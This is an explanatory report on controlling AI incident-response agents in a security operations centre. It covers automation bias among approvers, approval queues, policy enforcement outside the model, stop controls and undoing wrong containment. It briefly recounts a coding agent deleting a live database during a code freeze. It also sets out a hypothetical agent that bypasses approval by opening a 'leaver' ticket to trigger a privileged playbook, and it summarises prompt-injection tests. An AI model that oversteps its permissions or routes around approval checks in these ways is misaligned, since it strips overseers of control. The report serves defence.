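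The 54% matters more than the comparison for approval requests, because a request to contain something usually follows a verdict of "malicious", and these analysts accepted about half of the agent's false malicious verdicts. The scoring gave them some reason to suspect emails, since they earned four points for spotting a malicious one and one point for recognising a harmless one. They also confirmed 88% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts. If Calder's approvers performed like this on the payment service account from the earlier cost calculation, the agent should act immediately at about 54% confidence instead of 73%, because waiting for a person would be less useful.

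To address the missed threats, Bono proposes no longer showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it anyway. This saves time but removes a check, though a weak one. The same finding better supports giving analysts a small random sample of cleared emails with the agent's verdict hidden.

Analysts in the university SOC were less compliant. They kept some or all of the assistant's text on 91% of the 108 tickets but kept its recommendation on only 69%. All 34 recommendations they dropped were among the 70 tickets that the assistant had called uncertain or malicious, so they rejected nearly half of the proposals in that group. They never added a stronger action than the assistant had proposed. These were the SOC's more experienced analysts, they chose which tickets to bring, and no one independently established who was right. Even so, the results are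 good evidence that people can use a machine's investigation without accepting its conclusion.

Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. The missed threats in Bono's trial are an exception. In interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that most rejected language models for core decisions such as detection, and over-reliance was a central worry. Worrying about over-reliance may not prevent it, since the analysts in Bono's trial knew that one in twenty "not malicious" verdicts was wrong and still missed threats.

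An average improvement in accuracy can hide this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices were 7% more accurate with an AI assistant, and notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product. An approver is there to catch the machine's errors, so a team should separately measure accuracy on cases where the machine is wrong.

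The effort needed to approve or reject a request also affects the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason for "Reject" but none for "Approve" therefore pushes analysts towards approval.

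### Judging before seeing the recommendation

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, published in July 2026, proposes that approvers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. A reviewer who adopts the machine's mistakes adds much less protection than one who judges independently. Suppose an agent clears 50 malicious emails. At the 17% miss rate of Bono's unaided analysts, a human reviewer would also miss about 8 of them. At the 46% rate of the analysts who saw the verdict, the reviewer would miss 23.

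The proposal includes no experiment and presents the effect of the order as a testable hypothesis. A medical study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), gives a partial indication. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 38 times (about 7%), and good advice corrected a mistaken one 29 times. So people can still abandon a correct answer after committing to it. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

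Hiding the recommendation in an approval request is also difficult, because the analyst receives a request only when the agent proposes an action. Calder could first show the timeline and the evidence for and against an attack, ask the analyst to choose "attack", "harmless" or "can't tell", and then reveal the proposed action. To stop "attack" from being the obvious answer, Calder would need to mix in some cases that the agent has classified as harmless.

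Nobody has measured how much time this procedure would add in a SOC. Reading the evidence shouldn't count as added time, since a proper review includes it, but the extra step and the mixed-in cases do. If the procedure added one minute to a four-minute review, the increase would seem small for a single request but could add up to a lot of time in a busy queue.

### How a queue turns four minutes into an hour

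Suppose one analyst can clear 15 requests an hour on average, at four minutes each, and requests arrive at random. If *μ* is the number the analyst can clear per hour and *λ* the number that arrive, the mean time from a request's arrival to its decision is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

in hours. Another way to write this is to divide the four-minute review by the share of the analyst's time that is free. At 12 requests an hour, the analyst is free a fifth of the time, and four minutes divided by a fifth is 20 minutes.

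| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Mean time to a decision | Share taking over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 8 minutes | 15% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 78% |

The last column assumes the analyst still reviews a request after its deadline. At 14 requests an hour, Calder's 15-minute fallback would then apply to about four in five requests.

Waiting times grow so quickly because an analyst can't save idle time for later. Ten quiet minutes at 10:00 don't help when five requests arrive together at 11:00, and an analyst who is busy 93% of the time has almost no spare time to catch up afterwards.

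The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that many reviews are short and a few are long, and that one analyst takes requests in order and does nothing else. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average at 12 requests an hour would be 12 minutes instead of 20. The formula also gives a long-run average, so if a shift began with an empty queue and 14 requests arrived each hour, the shift would probably end before the average reached 60 minutes.

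The assumption that requests arrive independently fails during an attack, and waits get longer. If malware spreads and the agent sends 20 requests within a minute, the last one waits 80 minutes even if the queue was empty. The analyst should at least see the requests with the most urgent deadlines first.

Giving the analyst one more minute to form a judgement before seeing the recommendation would cut capacity from 15 requests an hour to 12. If requests arrived at 7.5 an hour, the mean time to a decision would rise from 8 minutes to about 13. If they arrived at 12 an hour, the queue would grow without limit. The procedure is therefore practical only for a team that sends few requests and for actions that can wait a few minutes.

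At 14 requests an hour, a second analyst sharing the queue would cut the mean time from 60 minutes to about 5. Reducing requests to 12 an hour instead would cut it to 20 minutes without adding to salary costs.

### Whether approval survives at scale

The case against requiring approval for every action is that people stop reading the requests. Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* contrasts a reviewer who checks 10 outputs a day with one who faces 100,000 and "approves whatever arrives". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up reviewing what their AI assistants showed them because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Some users switch approval prompts off, which was a factor in 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

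*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewer fatigue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. On a set of 125 actions by coding agents, sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of the actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Under a policy that sent most routine actions for review, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time.

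Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Nobody has fitted the curve to real people, so the percentages are unreliable. The direction of the effect is still plausible, so a cautious manager who requires approval for everything could make the company less safe.

Security executives disagree about whether to keep a human in the loop. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Vodafone's security chief, Emma Smith, says that doing so is not a long-term solution for operations at scale, and Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, which sells security products, calls it too slow against attacks by AI agents. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx argues that many organisations lack the maturity to let AI control their security. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a company can remove people from some decisions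 and keep them in others. PayPal's security chief, for example, said that his company had removed people from "some high-confidence use cases".

The usual answer is to require approval only for the few actions with serious consequences. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to do this, in which rules forbid some actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. Calder's policy works similarly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* hypothesizes that auditing a sample of automatic, reversible actions would catch more mistakes than asking for approval each time. This hypothesis is also untested, but it fits the queue calculation because an audit can wait until the analyst has time for it.

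This reply is right for most response actions, but an incident lead who gets two requests a year will be out of practice when the phone rings at 03:10. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to an old finding that people lose the skills they need to take over from a machine as it does more of their work. Calder would need to practise these decisions on invented attacks, because real ones won't provide enough experience.

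### Signs that nobody is checking

The clearest warning that analysts aren't reviewing requests is that they approve nearly all of them within seconds. Even the volunteers who saw only a bare description in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds, so an analyst who approves account suspensions in three seconds can't be reading the evidence. A high acceptance rate alone is weaker evidence, because most of a good agent's proposals should be approved. It becomes suspicious when it is too high for the agent's known error rate. If 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong, an analyst who caught every mistake would have less than a 1% chance of approving 100 in a row.

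Calder's logs could show other signs. Review times may fall over several months while the acceptance rate stays the same. Analysts may stop opening the linked evidence, or start approving requests in batches at the end of a shift. If most requests end in the fallback, the company has automatic response with a 15-minute delay, even if its policy describes it differently.

A team should be especially careful about treating past approvals as proof that an agent should have more authority. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggests in IT Brew that companies log an AI's decisions, have a person review whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the person as agreement approaches 100%. If that person sees the AI's decision first, tiredness and automation bias will both raise the agreement rate. Calder should calculate the rate only from cases that the analyst judged without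 seeing the agent's answer, including some where Calder already knows the agent was wrong.

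## Enforcing limits outside the AI model

Calder's policy has no effect until something makes the agent follow it. The easiest way is to add it to the agent's prompt, the instructions that the language model reads before each task. One line might be, "Never disable a service account without the incident lead's approval." The agent will usually comply, but it can still disable the account, and only the model's interpretation of that line prevents it from doing so.

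### Why an instruction isn't a limit

A model can misapply a clear instruction. If a service account has a name like an employee's, the agent may not apply a rule about service accounts to it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The vendor responded with measures that do not depend on the agent following instructions. It separated development data from live data, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

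A response agent also has to read text that attackers wrote, such as phishing emails and scripts. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to make safe. A database can treat a user's text purely as data, never as a command, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this, and recommends using ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do.

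Crude attempts to exploit the weakness rarely work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested two models on logs with instructions planted in every attacker-writable field of the attack's events. One model closed a single case because of the planted text, and the other closed none. The paper describes this as a weak test because the text was fixed. A real attacker could keep revising it.

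*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test that offered a $5,000 bounty for manipulating an agent. Under a permissive policy, social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy that separate software enforced, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke works for the company behind that software. The zero success rate is less impressive than it looks because the software refuses a forbidden action even when an attacker has fooled the model. The result is good evidence that the check ran, but it doesn't show that the policy allowed the right actions.

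Calder should still put the policy in the prompt so that the agent wastes less of the analysts' time on requests that break the rules.

### One suspension from request to record

In an enforced design, the agent has no command for disabling accounts and can only ask other software to do it. The daytime suspension of the payments clerk might go like this:

1. At 14:17, the agent submits a structured request with the action, the account's unique ID, the case number and links to the evidence.
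2. A policy service, which contains no language model, checks the action, target and conditions. The agent's confidence is just below the daytime threshold, so the service asks an analyst.
3. At 14:21, the analyst approves. The service issues an approval that works once, for this request only, until 14:31.
4. The service checks that the situation hasn't changed and sends the command to an executor, a small program whose identity can disable staff accounts.
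5. The executor disables the account and checks with the identity system that the change took effect.
6. The policy service and the executor record each step in a log that the agent can't edit.

The policy service should look up the target's account type in the identity system rather than rely on the agent's description. Otherwise, an agent that mislabeled the payment service account as a staff account could get it disabled under the wrong rule. The service should also take the time from its own clock and run the 15-minute timer for unanswered requests.

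Confidence is harder to verify because it comes from a model, even if Calder uses a separate model to calculate it. The limits on action and target are therefore more dependable than the confidence threshold. *ActGov* (2026) makes a similar compromise by using fixed rules to decide whether an action may run and a language model only to supply particular facts, such as whether a value came from the user or from an untrusted email.

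*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lets the policy service allow a request, deny it or send it to a person, and has every decision recorded, even if the action doesn't go ahead. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts, so a series of recorded refusals may reveal them early.

The check itself takes almost no time. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, while the analyst in this example took four minutes.

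### What the approval covers

An approval to disable the clerk's account shouldn't work on her manager's. One safeguard is to store the approval with a hash, a short code calculated from the request that changes if any detail of the request changes. The executor recalculates the hash and refuses to act if it differs. Clawthority, a policy plug-in for the agent software OpenClaw, uses such hashes to deny any request that changes after approval. OpenClaw's *safer than yolo auto mode for exec approvals* describes a similar check on commands.

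*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a procedure in which the software may clean up a command's details after a person approves it and before it runs. Calder should do any cleanup before approval, so that the analyst approves the command that will run.

Approvals also need to expire, or one given on Monday could be used to disable an account on Friday. OpenClaw offers "allow-once" and, for requests that support it, "allow-always", which saves a lasting permission. A lasting permission is convenient for a harmless command, but for account suspensions it would let one tired analyst change the limit on automated suspensions with a single click.

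A matching hash doesn't show that the facts are still the same. If the clerk answers her phone at 14:22, confirms that she is travelling and explains the forwarding rule, and a second analyst closes the case before the executor acts, the executor still holds a valid approval for an action that is now wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, warns that attackers can exploit stale "allow" decisions. It recommends checking authorisation again for each request.

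Calder's policy service could check just before execution that the case is still open and that the account type and policy haven't changed. It shouldn't cancel an approval whenever new evidence arrives, because new log entries appear constantly during an attack and no approval would last long enough to use.

### Separate identities for reading and acting

David C cites a simple rule for limiting the damage from planted text: a model reading somebody's content should have no more privileges than that person. A response agent routinely reads intruders' content, so by this rule it shouldn't be able to change anything.

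Separate credentials make this workable. The agent's identity can read logs and emails but can't write to any system, while the executor's identity can change accounts but accepts only structured commands. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance suggests a similar split between "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, with credentials for high-impact actions issued only when needed. It also says organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out many response actions.

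GitHub uses this split in its Agentic Workflows product. The agent has read-only tools, and separate software holds its proposed changes until the agent finishes, then runs fixed checks on them. In incident response, waiting for the investigation to end would give the intruder more time, so the policy service should handle each action as soon as the agent proposes it.

Calder also needs more than one executor identity. The first could disable and re-enable ordinary staff accounts, but not delete them or change administrators' accounts. A second could handle service accounts, using credentials that become available only after the incident lead approves. If somebody mistyped a rule and let the agent disable any account, the identity system would still block the first executor from disabling the payment service account. Calder would have more credentials to protect, although an intruder could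 do less with each one.

The log needs the same separation. In one of the guidance's examples, a user asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent's broad write access lets it delete the logs. The guidance recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Calder should also keep SOC administrators from editing the response log, in case an intruder takes over one of their accounts.

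Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* says each record should include what triggered the action, the evidence available at the time, what changed and who approved it. Saving the evidence matters because it can change later. Somebody presumably corrected the warehouse laptop's label after the agent isolated it. Without a record of the old label, the agent's decision would look inexplicable.

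### An old playbook with broader rights

An agent may still be able to get around these limits through another tool. Suppose Calder's IT department has a playbook for departing employees. When somebody opens a "leaver" ticket, the playbook uses an administrator's identity to disable the employee's account and wipe their work phone. The response agent can open tickets freely because opening one seems harmless.

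While investigating the clerk's account, the agent finds that "leaver" tickets get accounts disabled quickly, so it opens one. The playbook disables her account without a policy check or approval, and also wipes her phone. The agent uses only permissions it has, and this can happen without anyone attacking it.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its rights on behalf of a requester that lacks them. This can also hide who was responsible, since the identity system would log the action under the playbook's name rather than the agent's.

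To find such routes, Calder should list every identity that can disable an account, then trace what can trigger each one to act. Checking only the agent's own tools would miss the playbook. Calder could make the playbook send its requests through the policy service, with a record of who opened the ticket. It could also stop the playbook from accepting tickets from agents. Permission to edit detection rules needs the same care, because a custom rule in Defender can disable accounts.

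Calder should repeat this check whenever someone adds a tool or a playbook. Security Boulevard warns that agents accumulate permissions over time, and that one automated action can trigger a playbook that triggers others.

### Stopping the agent from outside

A stop control has to work even if the agent is malfunctioning or an attacker has influenced it, so a message telling the agent to stop isn't enough. Calder's stop control should make the policy service refuse all new requests and withdraw the executors' credentials. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a halt from outside the model is the only control that still works if an attacker has compromised the model and every check that depends on it. An independent program could also trigger the halt, as long as a person is responsible for its settings.

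The stop control must also cancel unused approvals and pending commands. Defender retries isolation on offline devices, so without this cancellation, a laptop that was off on Monday could be isolated on Wednesday, long after someone stopped the agent.

Stopping the agent should leave existing containments in place, because releasing every account at once could let intruders back in. Analysts also need their own credentials so they can keep responding by hand. An intruder would benefit from stopping the agent during an attack, so using the stop control should alert everyone on call.

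### What product documentation leaves open

Three products show how differently vendors and projects document these controls:

| | Wazuh Autopilot's *Policy and Approval System* | Clawthority | CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | A separate service checks actions and approvers | A plug-in outside the model checks each tool call | Role-based access controls |
| What an approval covers | One plan in one case, once, until it expires | The exact action, target and contents | Not stated |
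| Log | Every decision, with a reason code | Append-only | "Audit-ready" |
| What to verify | Whether a plan can change after approval | Which actions the default mode allows | Approval expiry, re-checking, and who can edit the logs |

CrowdStrike's page is marketing material, so the missing details don't mean the product lacks these controls. Customers should ask CrowdStrike about them and test the answers.

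Wazuh Autopilot is an open-source project that adds AI agents to the Wazuh security platform. Its settings let a customer label a server "critical" and require an administrator's approval for actions on it. But the service that enforces limits doesn't check this label. A language-model agent called Policy Guard assesses it, and the agent's findings are only advisory. The approval requirement therefore has the same weakness as an instruction in a prompt, though customers may think it is a firm limit.

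Wazuh Autopilot ties an approval to a plan's ID number, but its documentation doesn't cover whether someone can edit the plan after approval. The documentation is also inconsistent about whether Policy Guard or the enforcing service checks the approval.

A rule against duplicates could also delay a necessary action. By default, the software refuses to repeat a successful action on the same target within an hour. If an old script re-enabled the clerk's account ten minutes after the agent disabled it, the agent would have to wait another 50 minutes to disable it again. The settings include a check for whether an action is still in effect, but the documentation describes these checks as labels, so the check wouldn't shorten the wait.

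Other names can mislead. OpenClaw's policy feature "does not enforce tool calls at runtime", according to its documentation. Clawthority's default mode allows everything except certain critical actions, so customers shouldn't assume it blocks an action they haven't listed. Uchibeke specifies a third answer that sends requests to a person, but the published software doesn't implement it yet. The software also assumes the agent's platform calls the policy check every time, so it wouldn't catch an action that ran through the old playbook.

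### A short acceptance test

Calder can test its design in an afternoon with two unused staff accounts, A and B. The tester should send requests directly to the policy service with the agent's credentials. If the tester asked the agent to break a rule, the agent might decline, and enforcement would go untested.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Asks to delete account A | The service refuses and logs the reason. Account A still exists |
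| Changed target | Gets approval to disable A, then changes the target to B | The executor refuses. Both accounts stay enabled |
| Expired approval | Gets approval to disable A, then uses it after it expires | The executor refuses until somebody approves a new request |
| Unavailable policy service | Turns the service off, then tries to use an unexpired approval to disable A | Nothing runs, and the on-call analyst gets an alert |

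The tester should check each result in the identity system rather than trust the agent's report. The tester should also confirm that a valid request to disable account A succeeds, because a system that refused every request would pass all four tests. The tester should then try to disable account B through the "leaver" playbook. This attempt should also fail without approval.

The last test involves a trade-off, because if nothing can run while the policy service is down, an intruder who disables the service also disables automatic containment. If Wazuh Autopilot can't load the policy, it refuses actions in production mode but allows them with a warning in "bootstrap" mode, which is meant for testing. A company that forgot to switch to production mode would have no enforced policy during such a failure.

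Calder would do better to refuse even minor actions, such as isolating a staff laptop, when the check is unavailable. The earlier cost calculation might favour acting anyway, but without the check the executor would have no reliable way to tell a staff laptop from the one that prints the warehouse's labels, or to know that somebody had used the stop control. Calder would also do well to run a second copy of the policy service on separate equipment and make sure the on-call analyst can still isolate a laptop by hand.

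## Preventing and reversing wrong containment

Calder's policy service checks requests one at a time, so every suspension can comply with the policy even if the agent suspends all five clerks who can release payments in the same morning.

### How reasonable actions add up to an outage

The risk that several account suspensions are all wrong depends on whether the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose 5% of the agent's suspensions are wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the chance that five suspensions were all wrong would be about one in three million. If one faulty detection rule flagged all five accounts, the chance could be as high as 5%.

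Security software also makes it easy to repeat a mistake across many devices. Microsoft describes how an analyst using Defender can search the logs and then isolate the devices in the results. If the search accidentally matches a harmless program on 300 laptops, the analyst could disconnect all 300 at once.

A single action can do as much damage if enough depends on its target. A company may use one service account to send payments, print delivery labels and run backups, so disabling it stops all three. Even revoking access tokens too aggressively can halt legitimate automation, according to NHIMG, a publication about machine identities. Isolating a domain controller can prevent people from signing in on uncompromised computers. If automation disables the administrators' accounts, it locks out the people who would normally fix the mistake.

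Enriquez demonstrated this last problem in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), a student paper for SANS. During a simulated attack on a small test domain, Defender's attack disruption disabled all 18 identities, including the domain administrator. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that this made the domain inaccessible.

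The test shows that automated containment can lock everybody out. Because Enriquez was trying to cause the shutdown, the test doesn't show how often this happens and provides little evidence of Defender's accuracy in ordinary use. An attack is also less likely to involve every account at a company with thousands of them. CSO Online doesn't report whether the test domain had any exclusions, and one excluded administrator account might have kept the domain accessible.

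Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. A spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on because opting out "materially increases risk", and that they can exclude particular assets and reverse automated actions at any time. But reversing an action requires an administrator who can still sign in. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, warned that attackers could use an unconfigured system to delay the response by disrupting administrators' accounts. A company can leave attack disruption on, provided it first makes sure an administrator could regain access.

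### The shortcuts that Defender deleted in 2023

An older incident that involved no AI agent shows how one error can spread through ordinary security software. On 13 January 2023, Defender began deleting program shortcuts from customers' Windows computers, at 08:51 UTC according to the cloud services company AppRiver (2023). The cause was a faulty update to a rule meant to stop Office macros from misusing Windows functions. Woodgate (2023) says in Microsoft's account of the incident, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, that it affected only customers who had set this rule to block activity. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* cites reports that Defender sometimes removed the programs as well.

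Microsoft's corrected update stopped the deletions but didn't restore the shortcuts. Customers had to run a separate recovery script, which Woodgate said could recreate Start menu links for "a significant sub-set" of the affected applications. A week after the incident began, AppRiver still listed the service as being restored. By 23 January, Microsoft had reached version 5.0 of the script.

A cap in Calder's policy service wouldn't have helped, because the rule ran separately on each computer and sent no requests to the service. Calder could have limited the damage by installing the update on 50 computers first and on the rest a few hours later. The delay would also postpone the other computers' protection against new malware, so it should be short.

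### Five accounts in ten minutes

Suppose Calder's policy service has an action cap that lets the agent suspend at most five accounts in ten minutes.

At 10:00 on a Monday, the IT department moves 60 salespeople to a new internet gateway, and their sign-ins start to appear to come from another country. The agent is 95% confident that somebody has taken over each account, above the daytime threshold of 90%, so it requests 60 suspensions within two minutes. Without a cap, all 60 people lose access, and re-enabling their accounts at two minutes each takes two hours.

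With the cap, the service allows five suspensions and holds the other 55. It then sends an analyst one request that lists all 60 accounts, because reviewing 55 separate requests at four minutes each would take almost four hours. The list shows that every sign-in came through the same address, and the IT department confirms that the address belongs to the new gateway. The analyst rejects the 55 held suspensions and spends ten minutes re-enabling the five accounts.

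For this to work, a hold caused by the cap has to override Calder's rule about unanswered requests. Under that rule, the agent normally disables a staff account if no analyst answers within 15 minutes, so the other 55 salespeople could lose access at about 10:17. The hold should also last until a person lifts it. If the cap reset every ten minutes instead, the agent could suspend all 60 accounts in just under two hours.

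The same cap does harm if the attack is real. At 02:17, an intruder is using stolen passwords to sign in to 40 staff accounts, and the agent correctly identifies all of them. It suspends five, then has to wait 30 minutes for the on-call analyst. The intruder can use the other 35 accounts during that time, which adds up to 17.5 account-hours. Letting the cap reset every ten minutes would only reduce this to 15.

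A similar cap on Defender would hamper predictive shielding, which Microsoft designed to contain exposed privileged accounts faster than a team could reset them.

Calder can set the cap by applying the earlier cost rule to the whole group of accounts. Suppose wrongly suspending the other salespeople during the day would cost $60,000, and a five-minute wait during a real attack would cost $20,000. The agent should then continue only if the probability of a real mass attack is above 75%. Its 95% confidence in each account isn't enough to show this, because one harmless change could have caused all 60 alerts.

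At night, a mistake might cost only $5,000, because most staff are asleep and somebody can restore their accounts before they start work. If waiting 30 minutes during a real attack costs $120,000, the threshold falls to 4%. The cap on staff accounts should therefore be higher at night, perhaps 50 instead of five. With that cap, the agent could have suspended all 40 stolen accounts immediately.

The agent should first suspend the accounts that could do the most damage. When it reaches the cap, it could still revoke sessions on the remaining accounts, a weaker measure that interrupts an employee for only a few minutes. Reaching the cap should also ring the on-call analyst's phone, partly because an intruder might deliberately use up the cap on accounts they don't need.

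A cap on the total number of disabled accounts can't protect a small team. Five people are 0.25% of Calder's staff, but they could be all five clerks who can release payments. Calder therefore needs a second rule that keeps at least two of those clerks' accounts active unless the incident lead approves otherwise.

Calder's cap also counts only the agent's requests. Defender could suspend more accounts through attack disruption, so Calder should set an alert on the total number of accounts disabled in its identity systems. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at a time to avoid slowing down the other devices that have to block them. That recommendation doesn't protect against a mistaken mass containment.

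### Keeping a way back in

An emergency account is an administrator account that a company keeps for when nobody can use the normal ones. Automation should not be able to disable it.

An emergency account is safer to exempt than an administrator's everyday account because nobody uses it to read email or browse the web. Any sign-in is also unusual enough to justify an immediate phone call. Calder could keep the credentials in a safe, require a hardware key, and have two people test the account every three months.

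Calder needs one emergency account in Active Directory and another that exists only in Entra ID. According to Microsoft, if the two systems share an account, attack disruption can disable it in both. Calder also has to exempt both accounts in every product and custom rule that could disable them, since an exclusion in one list may not apply elsewhere.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Defusing an In-Progress Active Directory Attack* describes a security team that needed administrator access to respond to an attack. An intruder had taken over a domain administrator's account at a European company and created another. The team disabled the intruder's accounts, created new administrator accounts and disabled the old privileged ones. If automation had already disabled every administrator account, the team would have needed an emergency account to make these changes.

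### Containing part of a server

Cutting off a domain controller completely can stop the whole company from working, so Defender identifies the server's role and blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic. Microsoft's list of supported server types includes domain controllers, DNS servers (which translate names into network addresses) and DHCP servers (which assign addresses to devices).

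Writing for Microsoft, Fenigshtein (2025) explains in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* that these servers have less routine activity, so a weak sign of attack is stronger evidence on them than on a laptop. In 40% of the incidents where this approach triggered, Defender intervened several days earlier than it otherwise would have. In another 40%, it acted on attacks it would previously have missed. But Fenigshtein doesn't give the number of incidents or say how often Defender acted wrongly.

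Acting on weaker evidence can make sense if the action is narrow, because a mistake then does less harm. This depends on Defender knowing what the server does. trackr.live advises customers to check that their critical assets have the right tags before they rely on automatic isolation. Calder's refrigeration server doesn't belong to any of the types Microsoft lists, so Calder would need its own restriction, such as blocking office computers while leaving the temperature sensors connected. Trend Micro, another security vendor, recommends excluding critical devices from certain response actions, which is safer for operations but leaves analysts more to do during an attack.

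Selective isolation similarly cuts a laptop off from the network except for chosen programs or addresses. Calder could have allowed the warehouse laptop to reach only the label-printing system. Deliveries would have continued, although malware on the laptop might have been able to attack that system.

The setting needs testing before anybody depends on it. Microsoft says that Outlook and Teams stay available only in their classic versions, so an employee with newer versions could lose both. In the same guide, Microsoft lists Macs as supporting selective isolation but says that email and messaging exclusions don't work on them.

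### When containment ends by itself

Automatic expiry limits the damage if everybody forgets about a containment. Microsoft put a time limit on Defender's automatic isolation "to prevent prolonged business impact".

By contrast, a manually isolated device stays isolated until somebody releases it, according to a guide from the security company Attic Security. Two laptops can therefore appear to be in the same state in Defender when only one will reconnect automatically. An analyst who expects both to reconnect may leave an employee offline all weekend.

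Expiry can also reconnect a laptop that is still infected, so Calder should have somebody review each case well before the time limit. If the investigation isn't finished, an analyst can isolate the laptop again by hand, then check after the original deadline that it's still offline. A test on a spare laptop would show whether the second command replaces the first in Defender.

### Releasing the warehouse laptop

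When the agent wrongly isolated Calder's warehouse laptop at 11:05, deliveries stopped for 25 minutes. To restart them, the team had to find the cause, decide that the laptop was safe and reconnect it.

The first sign of a wrong containment is likely to be a call to the help desk about a broken network connection. Windows displays a message when Defender isolates a device, but Microsoft says that other operating systems don't. The help desk needs to see current containments, or staff may spend half an hour looking for a network fault.

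Security analysts can misread containment too. In a 2025 incident that Enriquez describes, an employee entered a password on a phishing site, and Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in the security leadership, CSO Online reports. Checking the list of automatic actions first would probably have prevented the escalation.

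According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the Action Center keeps a history of actions, and the incident page labels contained devices and suspended users. The analyst should note which product acted and exactly what it did. "Release from containment" reconnects a device, while "enable user" restores a disabled account, and one incident may require both.

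Next, the analyst has to confirm that the asset is safe. For the warehouse laptop, this means checking that the suspicious program is the expected update, preferably by verifying the software maker's signature, and looking for other alerts. The warehouse manager's word isn't enough, because the manager mainly knows that deliveries have stopped. For a suspended account, the analyst should call the employee on a number already on file. Otherwise, an intruder could phone the help desk, complain about a mistaken suspension and get the account back.

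If the attack was real, the team has to finish remediation before releasing anything, or the intruder may get back in too.

Before releasing the laptop, Calder also has to stop the same update from triggering another isolation. A narrow, temporary exception for the update's signed file is better than exempting the whole laptop, which would leave it unprotected against real threats. The analyst can then release the laptop in every product that isolated it.

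The analyst should ask the warehouse to print a label, because a successful command doesn't prove that the laptop works. Attic Security similarly advises confirming with the user that access has returned. The status on the screen can be misleading. In one Trend Micro product, a command to restore a connection changes to "Queued" if it hasn't finished within 25 minutes, and stays that way even if the laptop later reconnects.

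Finally, somebody should record why the isolation happened, because "false positive" is too vague to help prevent the next one. Calder's record should name both the update and the outdated label, so the team knows to correct the label and look for others like it.

### When the release fails

A laptop that is switched off can't receive a release command. In Defender, the command waits until the device next connects, according to Attic Security. The case should stay open until then. Otherwise, an employee may return from holiday to a laptop that doesn't work while the help desk believes the problem is solved.

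A virtual private network (VPN), which many employees use to reach company systems from home, can cause a worse problem. If a laptop sends all its traffic through the VPN, isolation can also block its connection to Defender, so the release command never arrives. Microsoft recommends a "split tunnel", which lets Defender's traffic bypass the VPN. Calder has to set this up beforehand because it can't easily change settings on a laptop it can't reach.

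Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* suggests restarting the laptop first. If that fails, an administrator can download a script that forces the release, transfer it to the laptop and run it there. The script works only on Windows and only on the device it was made for, and it expires after three days. An employee working 200 miles away might have to travel to the office or receive the script by post on a USB stick, if company policy allows USB sticks. The employee will probably also need help from somebody with administrator rights.

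Older versions of Windows may not support the script, so trackr.live recommends testing the release process before it's needed. Calder should do this with a spare laptop on an employee's home connection, since a test in the office wouldn't reveal the VPN problem.

A device can also leave isolation by accident. According to Microsoft, changing certain firewall rules on a Linux device ends its isolation, so an administrator trying to repair the connection could put an infected server back on the network.

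### Effects that a release can't undo

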